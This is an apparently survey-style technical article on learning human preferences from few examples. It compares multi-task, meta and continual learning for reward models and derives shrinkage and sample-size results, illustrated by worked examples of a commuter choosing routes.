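# Data-efficient learning of human preferences: multi-task, meta and continual learning

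## Preference models and three ways of learning many of them

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that estimates what people want from their choices, their answers, and how they do a task. Engineers use it to rank films, teach household robots how an owner likes things done, and train chatbots to give replies people like. A system that works for many people, or for one person with many goals, has to estimate many sets of preferences, usually from only a few examples of each.

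Researchers have three general ways to use examples of one preference to help learn another. Multi-task learning fits a known group of preferences together. Meta-learning trains a model on past preferences so that it can learn a new one quickly. Continual learning takes preferences one after another and tries not to forget the old ones. All three come from general machine learning, where they are more often applied to images or text, and they are not clearly separated. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, use an appendix to distinguish meta-learning from related approaches and attribute the confusion to a lack of clear definitions. The definitions matter here because a good score in one setting can be very weak evidence of how well a method will do in another.

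### What a preference model estimates

A reward function assigns a number to each outcome, action or response, higher for what the person prefers. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) lists payoffs, values, goals, desires and utility functions as synonyms for it. Nobody can observe a reward function directly, so a system uses a learned estimate called a reward model. For chatbots, the usual method in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) is to give a language model a small extra layer that turns the model's final internal state into a single score for a prompt and a response.

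The evidence is mostly comparisons and demonstrations. A comparison is a person's answer when asked which of two options they prefer, and asking is called a query. A demonstration is a record of someone doing a task, such as driving to work or guiding a robot arm by hand.

Comparisons need a rule that links scores to answers, because people are not perfectly consistent. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model. If option A has score r(A) and option B has score r(B), the probability that the person picks A is

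$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A commuter's navigation app offers a coast road and a motorway. If the coast road scores 2 and the motorway 1, the difference is 1 and the model predicts that the commuter will choose the coast road 73% of the time. A difference of 2 raises that to 88%, and a difference of 0 gives 50%. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73% because, as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predictions.

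Training infers the scores from people's choices. The loss for each answer is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the option the person chose. With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the coast road and 1.31 if they chose the motorway. Training adjusts the model to minimise the total loss over all answers.

The rule assumes that each option can be described by one number, so if somebody prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the model can only represent that cycle as noise. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well, which seems right.

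### Reading a reward from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns high reward under a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead takes demonstrations and looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour would make sense.

People take wrong turns, so a method that assumed perfect behaviour would break on the first mistake. A common remedy is to treat the person as noisily optimal: better courses of action are more likely, but worse ones still happen. In symbols, a course of action τ with total reward R(τ) has probability

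$$P(\tau) \propto e^{\beta R(\tau)},$$

where β measures how consistent the person is. With a large β the person nearly always takes the best course, and with β at zero the person acts at random. The learner proposes a reward function, works out how probable it makes the recorded behaviour, and adjusts the proposal to make that behaviour more probable. The laborious part is working out everything the person could have done instead.

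When there are only two courses of action and β is 1, this formula is exactly the Bradley–Terry model. One can therefore think of a demonstration as a choice of one course of action over all the alternatives at once, where the learner has to fill in the alternatives. Lambert notes that IRL and reward modelling for chatbots address the same high-level problem, but their methods and concerns differ so much that people often treat them as separate fields.

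The problem with IRL is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Suppose the coast road scores 2 on scenery and 2 on tolls avoided, the motorway scores 0 on both, and the commuter takes the coast road most days. A reward function that counts only scenery gives the coast road a lead of 2, as does one that counts only tolls or an equal mix of the two. All three predict that the commuter takes the coast road 88% of the time (with β at 1), so more observations of the same commute would not distinguish them. If the toll then moves from the motorway to the coast road, a commuter who cares only about scenery will still take the coast road 88% of the time, but one who cares only about avoiding tolls will take it 12% of the time. A learner that mistook one of these commuters for the other would now recommend the wrong road, even though its reward function fit the earlier data equally well.

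There are also more general ambiguities. A reward function that gives every outcome the same reward makes all behaviour equally good, so it is compatible with anything a perfectly rational person might do. Doubling every reward and halving β also leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged, so we cannot tell from the data whether someone has strong preferences and chooses carelessly or has weak preferences and chooses carefully.

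Dafoe and colleagues observe that IRL often needs prior knowledge or some control over the situation to make useful inferences. Moving the toll is an example of control. Comparisons also give the learner some control, since it can choose which pairs to ask about, but it still learns nothing about trade-offs that its questions don't cover. One obvious source of prior knowledge is what other people in similar situations wanted. The methods that follow use this source.

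### Why each task brings so little data

An answer to a two-way comparison carries at most one bit of information, and people get tired of answering. Demonstrations carry more information but take longer to make. A designer also cannot simply ask people to write down their reward functions. Dafoe and colleagues argue that people probably cannot completely express their preferences about broad matters, may lack conscious access to them, and may have reason to misreport them where interests conflict.

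The data behind *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) came from fifty people who watched software agents learn three video games and scored their behaviour as it happened. Each person gave five minutes of feedback on a bowling game and ten minutes on each of two search-and-pursuit games. Ji and Chen describe this as the largest human study so far in its line of work, and it produced about 21 hours of feedback in total.

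Ji and Chen get more from these minutes by turning scores into comparisons. Within a window of ten scored clips, which covers five seconds of feedback, they compare every clip with every other, which gives 45 pairs. If two scores differ by less than 5% of the full range, they count the pair as a tie. The 45 pairs still rest on ten human judgements, so they add little evidence. But Ji and Chen suspect that people change their standards as an agent improves, and they find that the same person sometimes gave very different scores to similar behaviour. Comparing clips only within a window reduces this problem, because a person's standards have little time to change in five seconds.

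In this literature, a task is one preference to be learned, with its own reward function. It can correspond to a particular person or a particular goal. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, cover both cases: the demonstrations may come from one expert pursuing different goals or from different experts pursuing the same goal. They express how closely the tasks are related through a prior, a probability distribution over reward functions before any data arrive. The same mathematics applies to both cases, but the designer should keep track of which one is intended, because what the tasks have in common will differ. One person's goals might share a strong dislike of being late, while different people's preferences over routes might involve the same factors, weighted differently by each person.

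According to *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), most IRL research at the time assumed that all the data came from a single expert with one fixed reward function, even though many applications involve several experts with different reward functions. Sometimes the learner does not know which expert produced which behaviour. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes multi-task IRL as starting from a mixed set of recorded behaviour, produced by one or more experts under different reward functions. The definitions below assume the easier case, in which every comparison or demonstration is labelled with its task.

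### The three objectives

Suppose 20 commuters have each answered 30 route comparisons for a navigation company. Let D_i be commuter i's data and L_i the loss on commuter i's answers, for example the average Bradley–Terry loss. The company could use the same 600 answers in any of the three settings, which differ in when each answer is available and whose answers count in the final test.

Multi-task learning minimises the summed loss over the known tasks, with all the data present:

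$$\min_{\theta_0,\,\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, L_i(\theta_0, \theta_i; D_i).$$

Here θ₀ stands for parameters that all commuters share, θ_i for commuter i's own parameters, and w_i for the weight that the designer gives to that commuter. This is the form in Vettoruzzo, Bouguelia and colleagues (2023), *Advances and Challenges in Meta-Learning*. Anything that one commuter's answers contribute to another's model has to pass through θ₀. If θ₀ is empty, the sum falls apart into 20 separate problems with 30 answers each, and nobody gains anything. (Designers can also leave θ₀ empty and add a penalty that pulls the separate θ_i towards each other, which is another way of sharing.)

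The test uses new answers from the same people. *Multi-Task Meta Learning* (2022) splits the data into training, validation and test portions, and reports performance on test data not used in training. The company might train on 24 answers from each commuter and test on the remaining six. A good result would show that the model can predict new answers from these 20 commuters, but it would not be evidence that the model can predict answers from anyone else.

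Meta-learning is about the twenty-first. It looks for shared knowledge φ, such as a starting point for training, that makes learning from a few examples go well:

$$\min_{\varphi} \; \mathbb{E}_{i \sim p} \left[ L_i\big(\theta_i'(\varphi, D_i^{\text{few}});\; D_i^{\text{held}}\big) \right].$$

Here θ_i′ denotes the parameters after adaptation to a few examples, D_i^held the answers not used in that adaptation, and p the distribution from which tasks are drawn. In practice, the company picks one of its commuters, adapts the model to five of that person's answers, measures the loss on the other 25, and changes φ to reduce that loss. It repeats this many times with other commuters. For the final test, it needs people whose answers were not used in this training. Hoppmann and Scholz therefore describe a split at two levels, which sets aside some whole tasks and also divides the data within each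 task.

The formula averages over tasks, so for generalising to new people, 20 commuters are 20 data points, however many answers each one gives. The newcomer also has to resemble the people in the training set, because a model that learned from motorists might be a poor starting point for a cyclist. Vettoruzzo and colleagues make the usual assumption that old and new tasks come independently from the same distribution, and they list adapting to tasks from a different distribution as an open problem.

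Continual learning changes the order of events. Tasks arrive one at a time. At step t the learner has its previous parameters, the data D_t of the current task, and at most a small memory of earlier data. It would like to minimise the average loss over everything so far:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{t} \sum_{i=1}^{t} L_i(\theta; D_i).$$

It cannot compute this sum because the earlier data are gone, apart from what is in the memory, so it has to minimise a substitute. In *φ-DPO*, Truong, Tran and colleagues (2026) use a substitute that combines a fit to the current dataset with a term that keeps the new model close to the previous step's version. In the example, the first commuter signs up in January, and the company keeps three of that person's answers and deletes the other 27. After the twentieth commuter, it tests the model on all 20, including the first.

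A model that once did well on that first commuter and now does badly has suffered catastrophic forgetting, meaning that training on later tasks has sharply reduced its accuracy on earlier ones. The multi-task formula shows how this happens. If every commuter had separate parameters θ_i and the shared part θ₀ never changed, training on commuter 20 could not affect predictions for commuter 1. Forgetting becomes possible when tasks share parameters that are still being updated. The sharing that reduces how much data each commuter needs therefore also creates the risk of forgetting. Freezing θ₀ removes that risk, but it also prevents the model from using later commuters' data to improve its predictions for earlier ones. Later sections cover how to measure forgetting.

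| Setting | Data at hand | Goal | Tested on | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task learning | All data from all N known tasks, together | Lowest summed loss over those tasks | New data from the same tasks | Little risk, because every task stays in the training sum |
| Meta-learning | Data from many past tasks, then a few examples of a new one | Lowest loss on a task's held-out data after adapting to its few examples | New tasks | Not part of the goal: past tasks are practice |
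| Continual learning | Data from task t and at most a small memory of earlier tasks | Low loss on every task up to t | New data from all tasks so far | The central risk |

Multi-task learning can cause negative transfer, in which sharing with other tasks lowers accuracy on one task. Negative transfer differs from forgetting because it can happen even when all the data is available. It can also occur in meta-learning and continual learning.

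### Cases at the boundary

The simplest way to use many people's answers is to pool them and train one reward model. By the definition above, this model has one task, because it contains one reward function and no θ_i. It resembles multi-task learning in that the training sum covers everyone's data.

The difference shows up when people disagree. Suppose 60 of 100 commuters firmly prefer the coast road, 40 firmly prefer the motorway, and each gives the same number of answers. A pooled Bradley–Terry model fits these answers best by giving the coast road a 60% chance of being chosen, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.41. That would accurately describe one rather undecided commuter, but all 100 have firm preferences. The model can represent disagreement between people only as noise.

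Pooling does not depend on how many networks one trains. Vettoruzzo and colleagues describe models that take a task descriptor as an extra input. The descriptor can be as simple as an index number or can include attributes of the user. If the company gives its single network the commuter's identity, the network can score the same road differently for different people, and the company is doing multi-task learning again.

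Pooling is also sometimes correct. Ji and Chen train one reward model per evaluator, have these models vote on which of two clips is better, and then train a final model on the votes. They report that agents trained with this consensus model did better in the more complex games than agents trained with detailed reward functions written by experts. This makes sense because the evaluators in each game were judging progress towards the same objective and differed mainly in attention and consistency. Although there were fifty people, each game was only one task. The same vote among the 100 commuters would send 40 of them down the wrong road. Whether different people are different tasks depends on what they want, which can't be determined from the format of the dataset.

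A continual learner that keeps all its data and retrains on all of it whenever a new task arrives is repeating multi-task learning, since each time it minimises the summed loss over all known tasks. This avoids the usual kind of forgetting but needs more computation. If 100 people join one by one and each retraining goes once through the data of everyone who has joined so far, the company processes 5,050 people's worth of data, compared with 100 if it trained only on each newcomer's data.

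How much that matters depends on the model. Truong and colleagues say that fully retraining large models takes a lot of computation and time, and Vettoruzzo and colleagues, writing about learning across tasks more broadly, say that earlier data are often too expensive to obtain or too large to store. Neither objection looks very strong for a small reward model and a few dozen comparisons per person. A continual learner can keep any share of its earlier data, from none to all, and the more it keeps, the closer it comes to multi-task learning. An experiment is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies how much the learner was allowed to keep.

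The hardest case to classify is multi-task training followed by adaptation to a new person. Suppose the company has used multi-task training on its 20 commuters, and a twenty-first arrives with five answers. *Bridging Multi-Task Learning and Meta-Learning* (2021) notes that multi-task learning offers no straightforward way to adapt to an unseen task. The company can still start from the shared parameters and train a little further on the five answers, which is fine-tuning, a form of transfer learning. Hoppmann and Scholz see the same pattern in foundation models (large pre-trained models that other systems build on), which follow the meta-learning test procedure when they are adapted but are not trained with the meta-learning objective.

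A toy example suggests that the training objective can matter even if both routes end in the same test. Suppose the shared model is a single number θ. Ana's loss is ½θ², which is lowest at θ = 0. Ben's loss is 0.1(θ − 1)², which is lowest at θ = 1 and rises less steeply. Minimising the sum of the two losses puts θ at 0.17, close to Ana's optimum. Now suppose Ana and Ben each get a private copy of θ, and each copy takes one step of gradient descent, which moves parameters downhill on the loss, with step size 0.5. Ana's copy moves half of the way to her optimum, while Ben's moves only a tenth of the way to his. The starting point that minimises the sum of the losses after this step is 0.39. This is nearer to Ben's optimum than 0.17 was, because Ana's copy corrects more of its error during the step.

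Each start has the lower total loss on the objective it was chosen to minimize. Before adaptation, the plain-sum start has a loss of 0.083, against 0.114 for the start chosen for adaptation. After adaptation, the start chosen for adaptation has the lower loss, 0.049 against 0.060.

The gap between multi-task learning and meta-learning is modest here and may be modest in practice too. *Bridging Multi-Task Learning and Meta-Learning* shows that multi-task learning and a class of gradient-based meta-learning algorithms share the same optimisation formulation, and it stresses that many meta-learning algorithms take a lot of computation to train. However, Vettoruzzo and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a pre-trained language model on new text problems with varying numbers of examples. Starting from the pre-trained model beat starting from scratch, but the result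 still generalised poorly when the dataset was very small. Preference learning datasets are normally very small, so this is a reason to at least try the meta-learning objective. It is sensible to describe such a system as trained by multi-task learning and tested on few-shot adaptation. Comparing it with a "true" meta-learner then means comparing training objectives, and the comparison is fair only if both get the same past tasks and the same few examples.

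### Two other uses of "continual"

Anyone who searches for work on continual preference learning will run into papers that use the word, or the ingredients, for something else.

Ji and Chen's *Pref-GUIDE* has "continual policy learning" in its subtitle, meaning that the agent keeps training after the human has left. A person first watches and scores the agent, and then a reward model built from the recorded scores takes over as the source of feedback. This addresses a practical problem, since people will not score an agent indefinitely. But the agent works on one game throughout, and the reward model never has to learn a second preference, so it has no earlier one to forget.

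Truong and colleagues study continual learning in the sense used here. They train a large model that handles images and text on a sequence of datasets, which includes science questions with diagrams, then locating objects in pictures, then reading text in images, and they aim to keep it good at the earlier tasks. Their method adapts direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without first building a separate reward model. But here the "preferred" response in each pair is one that retains old knowledge and fits the new task, and the rejected response is one that shows forgetting. They use the Bradley–Terry formula in its usual form, with a reward that measures how well the model has retained old knowledge.

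So *φ-DPO* uses its preference loss to protect other skills, and the pairs do not record what any particular person wants. The results could still help someone build a continual preference learner, since a penalty on forgetting may work whatever the tasks are. Direct evidence about continual preference learning would need a sequence of people, or of one person's goals, each with its own reward function, in place of the sequence of datasets.

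## How shared structure reduces the data needed

One commuter's answers can improve predictions about another only if their reward functions have something in common. What they share affects how many fewer answers are needed, but the designer has to assume what it is before training starts, because the assumption determines the model. Most papers use one of four assumptions or a mixture of them.

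### Four forms of shared structure

The simplest assumption is that people differ modestly from an average. Person i's reward weights θ_i are then the population mean μ plus a personal deviation δ_i drawn from a Gaussian distribution. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026) describes how choice modellers use this assumption to estimate individual consumers' preferences from short purchase histories. For IRL, *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Habryka, 2018) adds a penalty of ½λ‖θ_i − θ̄‖² to each task's loss, where θ̄ is the current average over tasks. This amounts to assuming a Gaussian with variance 1/λ, so a larger λ pulls the tasks' weights closer together.

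A shared basis allows much stronger disagreement. It assumes that the same few dimensions, such as scenery, tolls and journey time, determine everybody's rewards, but people can weight them however they like. One commuter might love scenery while another finds it distracting. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) gives the usual formula for chatbots:

$$r_i(x,y) = e(x,y)^{\top} V w_i.$$

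Here e(x, y) is a language model's representation of prompt x and response y as a list of d numbers, V is a d × K matrix that everyone shares, and w_i is the list of person i's K weights.

A clustered model assumes that each person belongs to a group whose members all have the same reward function. Two clusters would perfectly fit the 100 commuters, of whom 60 firmly prefer the coast road and 40 the motorway.

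The last form suits one person with many goals. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) splits each task's reward function into a part θ⋆ that stays the same across tasks and a part R_t that is specific to the task. In the paper's driving example, θ⋆ covers courtesy to pedestrians and other drivers, and R_t might reward parallel parking. The learner knows R_t and has to work out θ⋆.

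| Structure | Formula | Assumption | What data on a new task must settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common mean | θ_i = μ + δ_i | Most people are near the average | How this person deviates from it |
| Shared basis | r_i = eᵀV w_i | A few dimensions matter, the same ones for everyone | K weights |
| Clusters | r_i = r_c(i), where c(i) is person i's cluster | Members of a group want the same thing | Which group |
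| Common component | r_t = θ⋆ + R_t | θ⋆ is fixed and the learner knows R_t | Nothing, once the learner knows θ⋆ |

Designers often combine different kinds of shared structure. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), a paper on image generation, uses a shared set of dimensions and assumes that people's weights on them vary around a common mean. A user with very few comparisons therefore gets weights close to the average.

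### What a common mean is worth

The saving is easiest to derive for a single number. Let θ_i be the amount by which commuter i scores the coast road above the motorway. The company has n noisy readings of it, each with variance σ², and the true values vary between commuters with mean μ and variance τ². (These are ordinary variances, unrelated to the logistic function σ and the course of action τ above.)

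If the company uses only the commuter's own average ȳ_i, the expected squared error is σ²/n. If it ignores the commuter and always guesses μ, the expected squared error is τ². It can also mix the two:

$$\hat\theta_i = w\,\bar y_i + (1-w)\,\mu, \qquad \text{expected squared error} = w^2\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + (1-w)^2\tau^2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight, and substituting that weight back gives the error:

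$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}, \qquad \text{expected squared error} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\,n + \sigma^2/\tau^2\,}.$$

The only difference from σ²/n is the extra σ²/τ² in the denominator. Knowing the mean therefore reduces the variance by exactly as much as σ²/τ² more observations would, however many the commuter has already given. Statisticians call using the mean this way shrinkage, because it pulls each estimate towards the mean.

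Suppose σ² = 4, τ² = 0.25 and n = 4. From the commuter's four observations alone, the company would have an expected squared error of 4/4 = 1.0. The known mean adds as much information as 4/0.25 = 16 observations, so sharing reduces the error to 4/20 = 0.2. Without sharing, the company would need 20 observations to do as well. The best estimate with sharing gives the commuter's own data a weight of only 0.2.

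A noise variance of 4 is about right for comparisons. When two options have nearly equal scores, one Bradley–Terry answer gives about as much information about the difference as a reading with variance 4, and less when the scores are far apart. This is a rough approximation with only four answers, but it suggests that people's answers are noisy enough for sharing to matter a lot.

In practice the company has to estimate the mean too. If it averages 20 other commuters who gave four readings each, the error is 0.24 instead of 0.20. So the company can get most of the benefit without a huge population, at least when it is estimating a single number.

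The average hides a cost for unusual people. Consider a commuter whose true value is 1.5 from the mean, which is three standard deviations. The estimate puts a weight of 0.8 on a mean that is wrong for this person, and the expected squared error is

$$0.2^2 \times 1 + 0.8^2 \times 1.5^2 = 0.04 + 1.44 = 1.48,$$

which is worse than the 1.0 from learning alone. This is negative transfer, and it occurs even though every assumption in the derivation holds. The break-even distance is 1.22, and about 1.4% of commuters lie beyond it if the distribution really is Gaussian. The company can't easily exempt them, because four noisy answers are not enough to tell who they are. More answers do shrink the damage: after 100 observations this commuter's error would be 0.07 with sharing and 0.04 without.

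A wrong guess about the spread is more serious, since it can increase the average person's error. If the company assumes τ² = 0.25 but the true variance is 4, it puts a weight of 0.8 on the mean, and the expected error across all commuters is 0.04 + 0.64 × 4 = 2.6. Learning from each commuter separately would give 1.0, and sharing with the right weight would give 0.8. Gleave and Habryka had a similar problem in their gridworld test, where both the weakest and the strongest penalties they tried gave erratic results.

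One remedy is to estimate τ² from the data. Raj (2026) does this in *PEBS* for people who rated chatbot replies from 0 to 100. Some raters are generous, and some use only part of the scale, so Raj starts with one reward model trained on everyone's preferences and fits a slope and an offset for each of 1,394 raters to convert the model's score into that rater's likely rating. Raj estimates τ² as the variance of the fitted slopes minus the part that sampling noise would explain. The formula for w above then sets how far to pull each slope towards the average, and Raj treats the offsets the same way.

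The typical error on held-out ratings was 25.52 points with one conversion for all raters, 23.73 with a separate conversion for each, and 23.33 with shrinkage. Most of the gain came from treating raters separately, and shrinkage cut the remaining error by 1.7%. Shrinkage beat the separate fit for 77% of raters and did no better or did worse for the rest. Raj also points out that a conversion with a positive slope never changes which of two replies scores higher, and accuracy at predicting comparisons was identical before and after conversion. The experiment therefore supports the arithmetic of shrinkage, but it is more about how people use a rating scale than what they want.

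### Counting the numbers in a shared basis

Suppose 200 people each have a reward function that is linear in 4,096 features, a plausible width for a language model's internal representation. Separate models need 200 × 4,096 = 819,200 parameters. A model with 8 shared dimensions needs 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 parameters for the basis and 200 × 8 = 1,600 for the personal weights. The total is 34,368, about 24 times fewer, and each additional person adds only 8.

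The number of weights isn't itself a bound on how much data is needed, although it makes the shared basis look attractive for few-shot adaptation. Eight comparisons generally won't determine eight weights. Eight answers can form only 2⁸ = 256 patterns, whereas placing each of eight weights on a ten-point scale means distinguishing 10⁸ = 100 million possibilities. That takes at least 27 answers, even from someone who never makes a mistake. Noise raises the number further, and uninformative questions can raise it without limit.

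The count can also overstate the data needed. Replacing V by VA and each w_i by A⁻¹w_i, for any invertible 8 × 8 matrix A, leaves every prediction unchanged, so 64 of the 34,368 numbers are redundant. A penalty on large weights can also let a model with 4,096 features learn usefully from far fewer than 4,096 answers, as in the one-dimensional common-mean example. Comparing 8 with 4,096 therefore exaggerates the saving over a sensible single-person method.

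All of this assumes that eight dimensions are enough. Experiments with many users' comparisons can test whether real users fit a shared basis.

### Bounds for learning from comparisons

A sample-size bound must account for noise, for which questions the learner asked, and for having to find the basis and the weights together. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, prove such a bound for N people who each answer n comparisons. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Their learner picks the basis and weights that make everyone's answers most probable. For each person, it then chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable reward function that still fits the data well.

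The bound concerns the gap between the expected reward of a target behaviour, such as the best possible one for person i, and that of the learned behaviour. With probability at least 1 − δ, and leaving out constants and a small regularisation term,

$$\text{gap}_i \;\lesssim\; C\sqrt{\frac{k\,S}{N n} + \frac{k + \log(N/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here k is the number of shared dimensions. S measures the size of the family of models, and for a linear basis it grows as dk + Nk, ignoring logarithms. In the example above, dk + Nk is 34,368, compared with Nd = 819,200 for separate models. C measures how poorly the compared options cover the behaviour that the target would produce, and it becomes very large if they leave that behaviour out.

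The two terms under the root reflect the two things the learner has to estimate, the shared basis and each person's weights. Everyone's answers help to locate the basis, so the first term is divided by N times n, and the contribution of the basis itself, dk, shrinks as people join. Only person i's own answers can determine person i's weights, so the second term is divided by just n. Park and colleagues also prove a lower bound proportional to √(k/n) for the hardest cases, so no method can avoid this part of the error. Other users' answers, however many, cannot replace the newcomer's own, and halving the error takes four times as many answers from the newcomer. The theorem for a newcomer who uses a frozen basis has nearly the same form.

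The assumptions are strong. Every person's true reward function must lie exactly in the span of the shared basis, and people's weights must spread over all k dimensions. If a company's customers all ignore scenery, for example, it will never learn a scenery dimension and will poorly serve the first customer who cares about it. Any two bases that explain the data about equally well must also be nearly the same up to a rotation, and the sample must be large enough for averages over the data to lie close to the true averages.

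Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, drop the requirement that an exact basis exists. They start from a pre-trained reward model with a d₁ × d₂ table of parameters and give each person a correction of the form BW_i. Everyone shares B, which has k columns, while W_i is personal and has k rows. Liu and colleagues assume that rewards change smoothly with the parameters, that the parameters are bounded, and that averages over the data are reliable. Their bound is

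$$\text{gap}_i \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{S'}{N n \nu} + \frac{k d_2 + \log(N/\delta)}{n} + \frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{\Sigma_{\text{tail}}}{N}} + b_i},$$

where S′ grows as k(d₁ + N d₂), compared with N d₁ d₂ for training every parameter separately.

The last two terms are the error from using only k shared directions. Σ_tail measures how much people's true corrections vary outside the best k shared directions, and b_i is the part of person i's own correction that those directions miss. Neither term shrinks as people answer more questions, but both are zero if everybody fits the k directions exactly. A person with very unusual tastes has a large b_i, so a form of negative transfer occurs here too, and more data doesn't remove it for this person as long as the model keeps its k directions.

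Liu and colleagues write that the number of comparisons needed per person grows as 1/ε for a target gap of ε. But the square root in their theorem implies 1/ε², so halving the gap takes four times as many comparisons.

For a square table, nearly all of the reduction comes from keeping each correction simple, and sharing B contributes only a factor of two. With a 4,096 × 4,096 table, 200 people and k = 8, training a separate table for each person involves 3.4 billion numbers. Giving each person a private correction reduces this to 13.1 million, and sharing B reduces it to 6.6 million. A newcomer must still fit 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 numbers, compared with 8 under a shared basis. Liu and colleagues describe their data requirement as similar to that of Park and colleagues, but this holds only when d₂ is small. Their experiment had plentiful data, with 5,373 comparisons from each of five annotators,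 and accuracy rose modestly, from 73.25% for the best competing method to 74.65%.

Both results need people to vary substantially along each of the k shared directions (ν in the second bound measures the weakest of them), and Liu and colleagues add that people should vary little in any other direction. So although Park and colleagues require diversity and Liu and colleagues conclude that similarity makes the shared part easier to learn, the two papers describe nearly the same population.

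*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) makes this kind of diversity central to its theory and tests the theory on simulated users whose rewards follow the assumed form. The loss from choosing the wrong option fell exponentially with sample size for 10, 50 and 100 users, much faster than the square-root bounds. The measure partly explains this, because each user had 100 options in each situation and small scoring errors add no loss once the learner ranks the right option first. Real people's rewards may not follow the assumed form, so the simulation supports the theory's reasoning more than its assumptions.

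Whom should a company ask, if it can afford a fixed number of answers? Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, bound the difference between a model's loss on its training data and its loss across the whole population of users. With m raters and n answers from each, and when m is large, the bound is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}\left(\frac{A}{n} + B\right)},$$

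where A is the average variance of the loss within a user and B is the variance of the average loss between users. More answers per rater reduce only the A term. With a fixed set of raters, some error remains even if each of them answers forever. For a fixed budget, the bound is lowest when every answer comes from a different rater.

This formula is only a rough guide for designers, because it applies to a model fixed in advance. One answer per person would reveal almost nothing about any individual's weights, for which the bound of Park and colleagues requires a large n. A reasonable compromise is to collect a moderate number of answers from many people to learn the basis, and then ask a newcomer as many questions as they will tolerate. Barreto and colleagues also show that when everyone agrees, a model that distinguishes between users may need more data than a pooled one to reach the same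 error, because it has to rule out differences that don't exist.

Park and colleagues find that using more clusters reduces disagreement within each one but gives the learner more reward functions to estimate. Their bound for clusters shrinks more slowly, roughly as one over the fourth root of n, so halving it takes about 16 times the data. They attribute the slower rate mainly to the proof, which has to cover every possible assignment of people to clusters, so clustering may do better in practice than the bound suggests.

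### Why unrelated rewards give no saving

Gleave and Habryka state that if the reward functions are unrelated, a learner can do no better than applying a single-task method to each one. This is consistent with the formulas above, in which the mean is worth σ²/τ² observations, a number that falls towards zero as τ² grows. With σ² = 4 and τ² = 100, the mean is worth 1/25 of an observation. Clustering would not help either, because it would put each person in a group of one.

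A shared basis saves no parameters when people's reward functions are entirely unrelated. For 200 such people and 4,096 features, the basis needs 200 dimensions to represent every reward function. That takes 819,200 numbers for the basis and 40,000 for the weights. Of this total, 40,000 are redundant, which leaves 819,200, the same number as for separate models.

Shrinkage can help a little even when the tasks are unrelated. Raj's method descends from the classical James–Stein estimator, which adapts the amount of shrinkage to the data. For three or more unknown quantities with Gaussian noise of known size, this estimator has a lower total expected squared error than separate estimation, whatever the true values are. However, the gain vanishes as the true values spread out, and the guarantee covers only the total. Estimates for some individuals can still be worse than under separate estimation,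 and a multi-task objective that minimises a sum does not prevent this.

Other people's data can only help a model learn what is shared and still unknown. If the company already knew μ and τ² exactly, data from another thousand commuters would not improve its estimate for this commuter.

### How several tasks reduce the ambiguity of IRL

In IRL, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Sharing across tasks can solve this problem, which more data on one task would not, as well as reduce the effect of noise. Amin and colleagues study a person whose reward function θ⋆ stays constant across a series of tasks with known rewards R_t. They show that two candidates for θ⋆ lead to the same best behaviour in every possible task only if they differ by a constant. Such a difference has no practical effect, so enough different tasks can in principle reveal everything that matters about θ⋆.

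If the learner can choose the tasks, it can find θ⋆ by binary search. Suppose a perfectly consistent commuter values the coast road at 0.3 more than the motorway, and the company knows only that the difference is between −1 and 1. With no charge on the first day, the commuter takes the coast road, so the difference is at least 0. The company then adds a charge of 0.5 to the coast road, and the commuter switches to the motorway, so the difference is at most 0.5. When the charge is 0.25, the commuter returns to the coast road, so the difference is between 0.25 and 0.5. If the company had watched the same commute three times without any charges, it would have known only that the difference was between 0 and 1.

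Amin and colleagues run this search for every state of the environment at once. In each state, the person can either stay or move to a reference state with a reward of zero, and staying shows that the state's total reward is at least zero. Each demonstration therefore halves the uncertainty about every state's reward, and O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations determine θ⋆ to within ε, regardless of the number of states. For rewards between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough for an accuracy of 0.01.

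This rate is fast, but each "demonstration" reveals what the person would do from every state, and the learner can set the rewards as it likes. The person must also behave perfectly, because one careless choice would make the search permanently discard the half of the range that contains the true value.

Usually a learner has to take tasks as they come, as in the second version of the problem. The learner proposes behaviour for each new task, and the person corrects it with a demonstration only if the proposal falls short by more than ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) that contains every value of θ⋆ not yet ruled out, and acts as if the centre were the true value. Each correction rules out the values on one side of a cut through the centre. The learner then draws the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining values, and this new ellipsoid has a smaller volume than the old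 one.

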